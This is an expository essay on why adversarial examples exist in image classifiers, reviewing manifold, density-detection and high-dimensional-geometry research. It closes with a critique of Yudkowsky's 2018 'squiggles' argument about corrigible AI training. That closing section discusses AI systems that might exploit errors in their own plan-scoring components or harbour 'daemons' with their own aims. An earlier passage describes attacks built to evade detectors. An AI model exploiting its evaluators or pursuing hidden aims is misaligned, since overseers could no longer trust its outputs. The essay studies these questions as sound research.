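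An attack works almost as well when it can't move along the manifold, but it has to go several times as far when it can move only along the manifold. By this measure, the nearest errors are off-manifold. However, the attacks on MNIST and ImageNet used the manifold directions more than random changes would, and only those on CIFAR-10 used them slightly less. Off-manifold directions dominate largely because there are so many of them (2,944 out of 3,072 for CIFAR-10), not because the network is especially sensitive to each one.

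The autoencoder is also a crude stand-in. Its copies of CIFAR-10 pictures were on average 7.88 away from the originals in L2 distance, while the successful adversarial changes were only about 0.3 long. Still, the split between on-manifold and off-manifold parts made visual sense. When an attack turned a plane into a "ship", the off-manifold part looked like noise, but the on-manifold part tinted the grass blue, like sea. When an attack turned an 8 into a "2", the on-manifold part began to open the loops.

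The tilting and dimpling accounts differ on how training on adversarial examples changes a network. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that such training removes the tilt, so that later attacks stay nearer to the manifold. Shamir and colleagues argue that it only deepens the dimples. On their account, the decision boundary becomes farther away in the directions perpendicular to the manifold but stays about as far away along it, so the best attack shifts partly towards the manifold's own directions. Both accounts predict changes that look more like the target class, so seeing such changes doesn't favor either one.

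### Density scores

A density model can test whether an image is off-distribution without an explicit description of the manifold. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) trained a density model called a PixelCNN on the CIFAR-10 training images. The model works through an image row by row and predicts each colour value from the values before it. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the actual values gives its probability for the whole image.

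They then attacked a classifier that labelled 92 per cent of the test images correctly, using several methods and a budget of 8/255. The PixelCNN had no information about the classifier or the attacks, but it typically gave the altered images probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than those of training and test images. The team turned each score into a p-value by ranking it among the scores of the training images. For example, an image that scores higher than only 499 of the 50,000 training images gets a p-value of 0.01. The p-values of unaltered test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for new draws from the same distribution. Those of adversarial images were far from even, though the deviation was smaller, but still clear, for two attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

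Song and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples mostly lie in low-probability regions and that classifiers fail on them because they were trained on too few examples from those regions. They compared this to training a network on handwritten digits and testing it on photographs of house numbers. One of their own results weakens this explanation for the failures. Random noise within the same size limit also pushed images into low-probability regions, but it reduced the classifier's accuracy far less. An image can therefore have low probability under the density model and still be classified correctly.

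A later test of their defence casts doubt on the first half too. PixelDefend uses the density model to repair a picture before classification, by moving each colour value towards the most probable one nearby. Song and colleagues had claimed that an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 was 46 per cent accurate under attack with this defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) tested it with attacks designed for it and found an accuracy of 9 per cent, compared with 95 per cent on unaltered images. The limit on changes to each colour value was about the same, at 8/255. So the classifier mislabelled most attacked pictures even after the density model had moved them towards values to which it assigned higher probability. If low density caused these errors, the repair should have removed most of them.

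### Detectors and their limits

Other groups looked for further signs that an input is adversarial. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested ten detectors that seven papers had proposed within about a year. Several missed adversarial examples even when the attack was not designed to evade the detector, and all ten failed against attacks that were. They concluded that adversarial examples need not have the properties researchers had believed were intrinsic to them.

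Their result changes how one should read the density scores. An attack that only tries to raise the classifier's loss does nothing to preserve the fine statistics of natural images, so it usually disturbs them. Measurements of the images it produces describe the errors that this kind of search finds first. Searches that also had to get past a detector still found errors, in images that the detector classified as normal.

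*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect detection to be hard, by proving that a reliable detector would yield a robust classifier. Suppose a classifier and a detector together accept and correctly label every natural image, and either correctly label or reject every image within a distance ε of one. Given an image z within ε/2 of an unknown natural image x, we can label z by searching everything within ε/2 of z for an image that the detector accepts, and using that image's label. The search must succeed, because x itself is in range. Any image it finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, and the detector accepted it, so its label is correct.

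The search would take far too long to run in practice, so the theorem doesn't produce a usable classifier, but it can be used to check claims about detection. A detector that caught every adversarial example within 8/255 would imply a classifier that withstands any change of up to 4/255, with no more training data than the detector needed. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results would have implied classifiers far more robust than any known. The theorem doesn't rule out a good detector, but building one would also solve robust classification, apart from the computing time.

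A more basic weakness of density models is that they can give high probabilities to inputs that are not typical. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images, gives higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. It concludes that probabilities alone cannot identify the training data or similar inputs, and that the models seem to capture low-level statistics rather than what a picture shows. Similarly, the density of the normal distribution above is highest at a point where no draw ever falls.

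One fix is to check whether an image's density is close to the usual value instead of whether it is high. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tested this on small batches of images and found that it does not always help. For one model trained on photographs of faces, CIFAR-10 images scored closer to the expected value than new photographs of faces did, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR-10 images and keep the faces. Two other kinds of model separated the two sets better, which suggests that the result depends on the model as well as the images.

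Together these results help explain what Song and colleagues saw. A model that responds to low-level statistics will tend to detect a faint pattern of noise on a photograph of a dog but miss the fact that a picture contains no dog. A low score is therefore fair evidence that something has disturbed the fine texture of an image, but a normal score is weak evidence that the image could have come from the training distribution.

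### Errors on the manifold

There may be errors on the manifold even if the nearest ones lie off it. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) found such errors for data that lie on two concentric high-dimensional spheres. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) looked for errors both on and off the manifold in the same networks.

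They needed images whose manifold they knew exactly, so they made their own. A program drew the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated each one, which gave 960,000 training and 40,000 test images of 28 by 28 pixels. The manifold is the set of all images the program can draw. They also used handwritten characters from EMNIST (an enlarged relative of MNIST), pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and photographs of faces from CelebA. They approximated the manifold of each class in these three datasets with a learned generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture.

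Ordinary attacks produced images off the manifold. The team made 4,377 adversarial letters with an L-infinity limit of 0.3 on the changes, and for each one searched for the closest letter that the program could draw in the same typeface. The closest letter was almost always the original test image, so the distance to the manifold equalled the length of the change, as expected if the change is perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST, where they approximated the manifold around each image from its 50 nearest neighbours.

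Stutz and colleagues also gave a short argument for why this happens. If training has brought the loss close to zero for all natural images in some neighbourhood, then moving along the manifold there leaves the loss unchanged, so its slope in those directions is zero. Any remaining slope must be perpendicular to the manifold, so an attack that follows the slope starts by leaving the manifold. The argument assumes that the network has learned the manifold near the image being attacked, so it does not apply where the network still makes ordinary mistakes.

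To find those places, the team searched over the program's settings instead of the pixels, looking for letters that the network mislabeled. The search could change a letter's position, shear, size and rotation within a limit, so the result was always a letter the program could have drawn. An error counted only if the image kept its true label, meaning that the original class was still the most probable one under the data distribution. For the other datasets, the search changed the inputs of the learned generator. The team found such errors on all four datasets, though they were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes usually altered more of the picture and made sense to a person, such as an 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar.

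Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, five networks for each amount, and attacked them all. As the number of training images grew, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. For fully connected networks, which have no convolutional layers, it stayed close to 100 per cent whatever the test error. The same contrast appeared with other attacks, norms and network designs. The researchers concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, of the sort that a test set measures, and that robustness to ordinary attacks is a separate property.

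The synthetic letters provide the strongest evidence. Because the program draws its settings uniformly, a misread letter whose settings lie within the program's ranges is as probable as any other letter in the set. It is therefore typical of the training distribution, and establishing this doesn't require a person's judgment or a density model. The learned generators provide weaker evidence. Some of their letters were misshapen, and most of the on-manifold faces did not look realistic, so a network may have mislabelled them because they were not quite natural. Test error was also less closely linked to on-manifold errors for clothing than for letters, which the team attributed to the quality of the generator.

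Given these findings, Yudkowsky's claim could refer to two kinds of error. Errors on the manifold are typical in the strictest sense, but they become rarer as the training set grows, and the test score limits their total probability. Errors just off the manifold persist at every training set size in these experiments.

An error of the second kind can have probability zero and still be a small perturbation away from ordinary inputs. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, develops a general theory of this by treating vulnerability as a property of the natural input instead of the altered one. The theory assigns each natural input the size of the smallest perturbation that would carry it to the decision boundary, then measures the share of natural inputs for which that size is below a given budget. The earlier rule, "sign of a + 10b", makes no errors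 on data where b is always zero and a is spread evenly between −1 and 1. But the distance from an input to the boundary is |a|/√101, so with a budget of 0.05, about half of all inputs are close enough for an attack to flip their labels. Huang also distinguishes whether a perturbation that crosses the boundary exists from whether a particular attack can find it, so a failed attack does not prove that an input is safe.

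### Three answers to whether they look typical

Images that cause either kind of error look ordinary to people, at least at the usual perturbation sizes. The changes that Song and colleagues made to CIFAR-10 images were barely perceptible, and a slightly rotated letter still looks like a letter. But people respond to what a picture shows and barely see changes in the directions along which natural images hardly vary, so they can't tell by eye whether the training distribution would ever produce these images.

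Most adversarial examples from ordinary attacks are off-distribution, according to both density models and geometric measurements. These are the errors that an unrestricted search finds first. Not all of a network's errors are off-distribution, because other searches have found errors that detectors did not flag, and the misread letters of Stutz and colleagues come from the data distribution itself. Yudkowsky's phrase, inputs that seem typical of the training data, therefore fits the standard adversarial example if "seem" refers to how the input looks to people, but usually not if it refers to probability under the training distribution.

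The classifier's confidence supports neither reading, since it can be very high for static. Salvatore and colleagues found the same problem in CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. Natural pictures typically score about 0.3 against a loose caption such as "an image of a cat", and static scores about 0.25. By starting from static and following the gradient, the team produced pictures that scored above 0.6, twice the typical score for natural pictures. The generated pictures varied along more than 135,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images by the same measure. When the team replaced the caption with a string of random letters, the number of dimensions stayed about the same.

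## From 2018: how close errors must lie to ordinary inputs in high dimensions

A test score limits how often a network errs on the training distribution, but it gives little information about how far the errors lie from ordinary inputs. In early 2018 Gilmer and colleagues studied how error rate relates to this distance, using an artificial task with a known distribution and a simple correct rule. They found that in a space of hundreds of dimensions, almost every input can be close to an error even when errors are too rare for a large test to reveal.

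### Two concentric spheres

Each input in the task is a list of 500 numbers, or a point in 500 dimensions. Half of the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and half over a sphere of radius 1.3, both centered at the origin, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point came from. A rule that checks whether the point's distance from the origin is above or below 1.15 would never be wrong. Because the distribution is uniform on each sphere, any error on either sphere is an error on the distribution, and nobody has to judge whether the misclassified point looks typical.

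Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million others. They then attacked it by moving points in gradient steps, returning each point to its sphere after every step so that its true label could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they trained the same kind of network on fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

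They also trained a simpler network whose rule they could write out in full. After a rotation of the axes, it computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "outer sphere" if the sum exceeds 1. The decision boundary is an ellipsoid. The rule is right everywhere only if every weight α lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. With 50 million training points, the network learned such a rule. With one million, it made no errors on ten million random points from each sphere, yet most of its weights were outside the permitted range. Gilmer and colleagues put the number of wrong weights at 325 in their text and at 394 in a figure caption.

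An invented case shows how so many wrong weights can give a perfect test score. Suppose half of the 500 weights are 0.5 and the other half are 1.1, so that all of them are wrong. A random point's squared length is spread almost evenly over the axes, so the errors in the weights largely cancel. On the inner sphere the sum is close to the average weight, 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.019. A point there is misclassified only if its sum is above 1, which is more than ten standard deviations away. On the outer sphere the sum is about 1.35, also more than ten standard deviations from 1, so no feasible test on random points would find a mistake. But an attacker can flip the label of a typical inner point by moving it about 0.36, shifting its length from the axes with weight 0.5 to those with weight 1.1.

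By a similar calculation, Gilmer and colleagues estimated that a classifier could ignore 62 per cent of 2,000 dimensions and still err only once in 10¹⁴ points. They also trained the simpler network further from a starting point where all its weights were correct. The average loss kept falling, but within 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Training reduced the loss by raising confidence on typical points, and this pushed some of the weights outside the correct range.

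A classifier can do this task without making these errors. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call the spheres under-sampled, and more data did fix the problem for the simpler network. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows how to build a robust classifier for the same data from the distances between points.

### Why rare errors can't stay far away

Gilmer and colleagues explained the short distances with an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shape of a given size has the least space near it. If a classifier mislabels a fixed share of the inner sphere, those errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single round cap. The average distance to that cap is therefore an upper limit for every classifier with the same error rate, whatever its design or training.

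In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere follows almost exactly a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√500, or 0.045. A normal variable exceeds its mean by 5.2 standard deviations about once in ten million draws. If a classifier mislabels one point in ten million and those errors form a cap, the cap therefore consists of the points whose coordinate in some direction is above 5.2 × 0.045, or 0.23. A typical point has a coordinate near zero in that direction, so it is only about 0.23 from an error, while two random points on the sphere are about √2, or 1.41, apart.

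On a sphere in three dimensions, a cap with the same share of the area would have a radius of 0.0006, and a typical point would be about 1.4 away from it. High dimensions are different because nearly all of the area lies close to the equator, whichever direction one takes as the pole, so even a cap with a tiny share of the area has to reach almost to the equator.

For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the limit is roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The limit rises very slowly as the error rate falls. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 per cent gives a limit of 0.10, and doubling that limit requires an error rate of about one in 600,000.

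To compare real networks with this limit, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 of them, using three designs and five amounts of data. The largest had eight layers and 29 million weights. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the limit. The errors on these spheres were therefore about as far from typical points as any arrangement could put them, rather than finely scattered.

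This comparison leaves out the most accurate networks because they made no errors in a million samples. Results from the first ReLU network suggest that the match fails for them. A cap at a distance of 0.18 would cover about 3 in 100,000 points on the inner sphere, so the ten million test points there would have included nearly 300 errors. The network made none, so its errors lay closer than the geometry requires.

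On images the gap is much larger. Gilmer and colleagues marked off a region of image space containing 1 per cent of the MNIST digits by cutting across the direction in which digits vary most. The average digit was 6.59 away from this region, but only 1.3 away from the errors of a convolutional network that mislabelled 0.7 per cent of the digits. A region marked off across a direction in which digits hardly vary contained only 0.01 per cent of them but lay 0.084 from the average digit, as the tilted boundaries of Tanay and Griffin would. At the network's error rate, errors could lie several times farther away than they do, so something other than isoperimetry has to explain why they are so close.

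### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) applied the argument to real images in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They used noisy copies of a single photograph, which nearly fill a sphere, although a set of different photographs does not. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each of n colour values, almost every copy lies about σ√n from the original.

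For a linear classifier, the share μ of noisy copies that it mislabels fixes the distance from the clean image to the nearest error:

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

If σ = 0.1 and the network misclassifies one noisy copy in a hundred, the distance d to the nearest error is 0.23. The noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie about 5.54 from the original, more than twenty times as far. In three dimensions they would lie only 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error, so that error's distance would not be surprising.

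Ford and colleagues then tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1 per cent errors and used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error was close to the linear formula's prediction. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. However, an attack that could target any wrong label reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

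Flat slices through three points (a clean image, an error found by random noise and an error found by attack) usually showed both errors in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets. In these slices, the adversarial example lies on the edge of a large error region nearest the clean image, and random noise occasionally lands farther inside.

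An isoperimetric inequality for the normal distribution guarantees that, for any classifier, at least half of the noisy copies of a photograph lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. It does not guarantee that the clean photograph is this close to an error, because a classifier could in principle label everything near the photograph correctly and still fail farther out. Experiments on trained networks have found errors at about this distance from clean photographs too, but with exceptions. One network trained on adversarial examples of MNIST digits resisted small changes better but was no more accurate on noisy images.

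Removing the errors in noise was also difficult. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 labelled 99.9 per cent of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5 per cent of test images with the same noise. Ford and colleagues also came across a failure that nobody had searched for. An ImageNet network labelled 57 per cent of heavily noisy images correctly when the researchers added the noise in memory, but only 10 per cent of the published versions, which were JPEG-compressed. People can barely see the difference between the two.

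### Theorems about every classifier

Other researchers asked whether adversarial examples are unavoidable for any classifier at all, including one that makes no errors on the data. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that images come from a smooth generator: a function that takes d independent normal numbers and turns them into a picture, and that never moves the picture more than L times as far as the numbers move. If no class makes up more than half of the data, then the share of images whose label some change of length η can flip is at least

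1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²)

At η = 2L this is 83 per cent. The generator can also produce the changed picture, so these changes stay on the data manifold.

Whether 2L is small depends on d. If the pictures are scaled so that their average length equals that of the generator's input, that length is about √d. With L = 1 and d = 10,000, a change of 2 is 2 per cent of the typical length, which would be a striking result. With d = 20, about what Salvatore and colleagues estimate for natural images of one class, it is 45 per cent, which is not small. Fawzi and colleagues noted that if human sight does resist small changes, a smooth generator with many input dimensions can't be the source of natural images.

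They also proved that leaving the manifold need not make an attack much easier. From any classifier, one can build another that replaces each input with the nearest picture the generator can produce, then labels that picture. The new classifier gives the same answers on the data, and an unrestricted attack on it must change the input at least half as much as an attack confined to the manifold. Shamir and colleagues had to change CIFAR-10 images about six times as much when they stayed on their approximate manifold. If their approximation is reasonably accurate, most of that gap comes from the networks they attacked rather than from the data.

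Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, made no assumption about a generator. They took pictures as points in a cube, with every colour value between 0 and 1, and assumed that the density of each class is nowhere more than U times that of uniform static. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. In the form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give after correcting a slip, the chance that a random member of the class is either mislabelled already or within an L2 distance ε of another label is at least

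1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

If the class were spread over the whole cube (U = 1), a change of length 1 would be enough for 99.3 per cent of its members. That change would be small, since two random pictures of CIFAR-10 size are 22.6 apart.

At ε = 1.74, the L2 length of a change that moves every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255, the formula guarantees nothing once U exceeds about 146,000. Volume shrinks so fast in 3,072 dimensions that U passes this limit even for a class spread evenly over a smaller cube in which each value covers 99.6 per cent of its range, and real photographs of frogs are far more restricted than that.

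Neither theorem distinguishes a mistake from a correct change of label. Both apply even to a perfect classifier, because they include small changes that really move an input from one class to another. Where two classes meet, these changes are not evidence of a hidden fault.

Shafahi and colleagues used enlarged digits to argue that the number of pixels is not the basic cause. Replacing each MNIST pixel with a block of b × b identical ones multiplies the dimension by b² but adds no information. They proved that the best achievable robustness stays the same relative to the length of the image vectors. If a change of a given length defeats every possible classifier of the small digits, the corresponding change for the large digits is b times as long. Ordinarily trained networks were nevertheless much easier to fool on the large digits, and the team blamed the training because the limit had not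 changed. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more fragile, with or without adversarial training, and the team attributed part of this to the greater variety of the photographs.

### Classes that occupy almost no volume

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) works out which distributions are exempt from the theorems. It proves that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all of its probability within a region of exponentially small volume. Inputs that withstand every change of length ε lie at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to their class. In high dimensions, almost none of a region's volume lies that deep, so a class whose inputs mostly withstand such changes must be concentrated in the small volume that does. For example,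 removing a layer 0.01 thick from the surface of a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves about four parts in 10¹⁴ of its volume.

Concentrating each class in a small volume does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could share the same small region. Pal and colleagues proved that one exists if the classes' regions are also separated by about twice the size of the allowed change. One of their examples uses the same kind of sphere on which Shafahi and colleagues had proved adversarial examples inevitable. One class is concentrated around a single point, with no upper limit on its density, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut between them is robust. The proof does not give a method for finding such a classifier from training data.

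In 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much volume real image classes take up, using photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and pictures from ten image generators. They fitted a box around the images in each class, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. For vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average class's box filled less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the cube, and the share was smaller still at higher resolutions. With volumes this small, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues gives a probability below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The volumes are rough estimates, because the researchers had to add many flipped, rotated and filtered copies to have enough images for the calculation, but they are far below what a guarantee would need.

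Without the theory to rely on, the team tested the effect of image size directly. They shrank the same pictures to four sizes between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. At each size they trained 16 classifiers, using four network designs, each with no defence and with each of three kinds of defence. For the most robust classifier at each size, they measured the mean squared change per colour value that was enough to fool it on 90 per cent of the images it had labelled correctly. This change fell about sixfold from the smallest size to the largest for the food pictures, and more than twentyfold for the generated ones.

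These figures are per value, and the largest images have 39 times as many values, so the total length of the change still rose somewhat. But if the extra pixels had only repeated their neighbours, the best achievable figure per value would have stayed constant. One of the designs, based on CLIP, resizes every picture to 224 by 224 before processing it, so its network always received an input of the same size. It still became about ten times easier to fool on vegetable seeds by the same measure. This suggests that the trend depends more on the number of values the attacker controls, or on the finer detail in larger pictures, than on the width of the network's first layer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the networks cause the trend.

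The 2026 textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* aptly calls the sphere theorem "a warning about geometry". In high dimensions, very rare errors can lie close to nearly every input, but this does not mean that a classifier of photographs must have such errors.

### How widely a confident label spreads

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed that the cause lies in the classifier instead of the data, and that a standard network is fragile because it confidently assigns each label to far too many pictures. They used a gradient search that starts from static to sample a class's confident set, which contains all the pictures to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9.

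Their main measure of the size of this set is the participation ratio. It starts from the variances λ of the sampled pictures along perpendicular directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2, while variances of 1 and 0.01 give 1.02, so directions with relatively little variance add almost nothing to the count. The figures of about 3,060 dimensions for a standard CIFAR-10 network and 10 for natural images come from this ratio. A second estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 dimensions for the network, compared with 20 for natural images.

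A simple model connects this number to distance. Replace the confident set with a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random picture to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. Two random colour values differ by a squared amount of 1/6 on average. The ellipsoid can make up for this difference along its own d dimensions, as far as its radius allows, but not along the other D − d. With d = 20 and a large enough R, the squared distance is 3,052/6, or about 509, which is nearly the 512 expected between two random pictures. In a simulation with a full-dimensional ellipsoid it fell to about 50. That is still a distance of 7, four times the length of a change of 8/255 in every value, so the model captures the direction of the effect but not the tiny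 distances of real adversarial examples.

The team then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of differing robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had confident sets with lower participation ratios, and these sets lay farther from random static. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250. The ratio was lower for a few of their classes, and for those the search turned static into recognisable pictures of a horse (ratio 140), a dog (133) and a deer (80). A network with 43 per cent robust accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and none of its pictures were recognisable.

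Strictly speaking, every one of these sets has all 3,072 dimensions, even for the most robust network, because a network's probabilities vary continuously with the picture. The networks differ in how widely the samples spread, and that spread depends on how one collects the samples.

For a standard network, the participation ratio depends heavily on where the search starts. Uniform static already has a ratio of 3,072. The search moves it only a short way, and the results still have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. A ratio of 3,060 therefore comes mostly from the static. If the team had started from photographs of other classes and moved them just as little, the samples would presumably have varied about as photographs do, with a ratio nearer 10 than 3,000. They did repeat the search for trucks starting from photographs, but reported distances and not dimensions. The distances were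 slightly shorter than from static, and the networks ranked in much the same order.

The starting noise matters less for the most robust networks. Their searches covered a squared distance of up to about 600, which is more than the squared distance between two unrelated pictures of static, so little of the original noise can have survived. The downward trend across the 18 networks is real, but it partly reflects the change in distance, because the search has to overwrite more of the static when a network's answer is harder to change. This doesn't establish that lowering the ratio would make a network robust, since nobody trained these networks to lower it.

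An earlier method starts from training images instead of static. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took an image from a class other than the target, laid a random flat slice through it and searched only within that slice for a picture that the network confidently gave the target label. Slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every CIFAR-10 class, which by their reckoning gives the confident set more than 3,000 dimensions. Drawing the starting pictures from other distributions had no effect, so the great extent of these sets is not just a product of the static. But Fort and colleagues found *higher* dimensions in networks that were more accurate or classified corrupted images better, whereas the later work found lower dimensions in networks that were more robust to attack. The two methods evidently measure different things,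 and it would be premature to treat either number as the cause of adversarial examples.

Like the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, the static pictures have little bearing on Yudkowsky's claim, because nobody would take them for typical inputs. The distances from photographs are more relevant, because a photograph changed just enough for the network to confidently label it "truck" still looks like what it did before. Such pictures are ordinary targeted adversarial examples, which researchers had been finding since 2013 without counting dimensions.

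## 2018: Yudkowsky's "squiggles" and Christiano's reply

Yudkowsky wrote about squiggles during an argument over Paul Christiano's plan for building safe AI. Christiano, another AI-safety researcher, hoped to train AI assistants on people's approval of what they did, then have teams of those assistants help people judge and train more capable ones, and so on. On 1 July 2018 Alex Zhu published *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of the plan. Yudkowsky criticised the plan in a long comment below the FAQ, and Christiano replied there.

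Christiano thought the assistants needed to be corrigible, but he did not expect them to learn every detail of what people value. The FAQ describes corrigibility as something close to trying to help the operator while staying extremely cautious about whether the help is real. A corrigible assistant asks when it is unsure what people would approve of, and does not manipulate them or resist correction.

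### The argument for squiggles

In his comment, Yudkowsky guessed that he and Christiano disagreed because Christiano kept reasoning "We train for X and get X", where X is the behaviour the training rewards. Yudkowsky thought that training for X produces something that mostly conforms to X but departs from it in odd places. A low average loss shows that the function conforms on most of the training distribution, but not how it behaves elsewhere. For example, the rules "sign of a" and "sign of a + 10b" give the same answers on data where b is always zero, but can give different answers when it isn't.

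Yudkowsky cited adversarial examples as evidence that the odd places exist. Image classifiers were the best-studied products of gradient descent and had excellent test scores, yet a small, deliberately chosen change to nearly any photograph could make them mislabel it. If gradient descent leaves such errors when it trains a network to label animals, he saw no reason to expect an exact result when it trains one for something as complicated as corrigible behaviour.

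Yudkowsky argued that a powerful AI system would produce adversarial examples for itself, without an attacker, whereas an image classifier receives one only if somebody makes it. His reason was that such a system searches for outputs that achieve a goal, and any output that does so is "weird compared to a random output". For example, almost no string of random characters is a working computer program, so a search that finds one has found something very unusual, which may be unusual in other ways too. If one part of a system proposes plans and another part scores them, the scoring part receives plans selected for their high scores, and some may score highly only because of an error.

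Yudkowsky expected squiggles to survive any increase in computing power that is possible in our universe. He granted that gradient descent could produce human-level thinking with enough computing power, as natural selection had. But natural selection optimized only for passing on genes, and it produced people who want many other things.

Yudkowsky also did not think that one AI could remove the squiggles from the next. Gradient descent has no aims of its own, but a capable system trained by it would have squiggles and might have its own aims, so nobody could trust it to train a faithful successor. The first system would also have to be very capable, since, as he put it, a person with an IQ of 100 will not build an aligned human with an IQ of 140 in a thousand years of trying.

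His comment covers two kinds of squiggle, one much more serious than the other. A squiggle might be a place where the behaviour breaks down under heavy optimisation. If it grew large enough, it might be a "daemon", a part of the learned system that pursues its own aims. Adversarial examples are evidence for the first kind. The misread digits and photographs of 2013 to 2018 showed nothing that pursued an aim, so the claim that a squiggle could be a daemon needs a separate argument.

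Yudkowsky also did not think that Goodfellow, who had helped to found the field, would have created a competitive form of supervised learning by gradient descent without squiggles "findable by powerful intelligence" by the time anyone was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with machine learning. He wished Goodfellow well, and would have recommended giving him a billion dollars if Goodfellow could use it productively.

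### Whose test the inputs pass

Yudkowsky's inputs were not in the training distribution but looked like typical members of it "from the perspective of the training distribution itself". Taken literally, this is close to a contradiction, because a distribution has no perspective beyond the probabilities it assigns, and an input it would almost never produce is not a typical draw from it.

He may have meant only that the inputs were not among the training examples. Squiggles would then be errors on new examples from the same distribution, like the misread letters in the work of Stutz and colleagues. But those errors became rarer with more data, which fits poorly with errors that nobody can remove.

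Later in the comment, he describes the inputs as not obviously different from the training distribution "except insofar as they exploit squiggles", which suggests another meaning. On this reading, an input looks typical if it passes every obvious test that someone could build from the training data without knowing where the network goes wrong. How many errors count as squiggles then depends on the tests. A faint shift can pass a crude test but fail one that accounts for how the data vary. Each further test rules out some inputs, and perfect tests would leave only errors at inputs that the distribution can produce.

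The PixelCNN of Song and colleagues was one such test, and adversarial images from standard attacks usually failed it. Carlini and Wagner designed images to get past ten detectors. Those images come closer to what this reading requires, although the detectors were far from a perfect set of tests. So the evidence in 2018 supported a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. Networks had errors at inputs that passed *some* reasonable tests of typicality, and people who searched for errors that would pass a particular test often found them.

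The rest of his sentence, which says the inputs break "what we think is the intended labeling from outside the system", is easier to defend. When two rules fit the data equally well, only someone who knows what the system's makers wanted can call one of them wrong.

Zack Davis, who writes about AI safety, put the idea differently in a 2024 dialogue, describing the inputs as typical from the AI's point of view "but not ours". The usual definition of an adversarial example is nearly the opposite, because it requires the input to look ordinary to people. Three kinds of input from earlier experiments show how far the wordings differ.

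| Input | Typical by the training distribution (Yudkowsky, 2018) | Typical to the AI but not to people (Davis, 2024) | Ordinary to people (usual definition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph of a dog with a faint computed pattern, labelled "cat" | Usually not | No | Yes |
| Static that a network confidently labels "truck" | No | Yes, if confidence is the test | No |
| A misread letter that the drawing program could have produced | Yes | No | Yes |

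No input can fit all three descriptions, because Davis's wording excludes what the usual definition requires. Yudkowsky cited the standard adversarial example as his evidence, but it fits his wording only if the test of typicality is fairly crude. Davis's wording describes fooling images better than it describes altered photographs.

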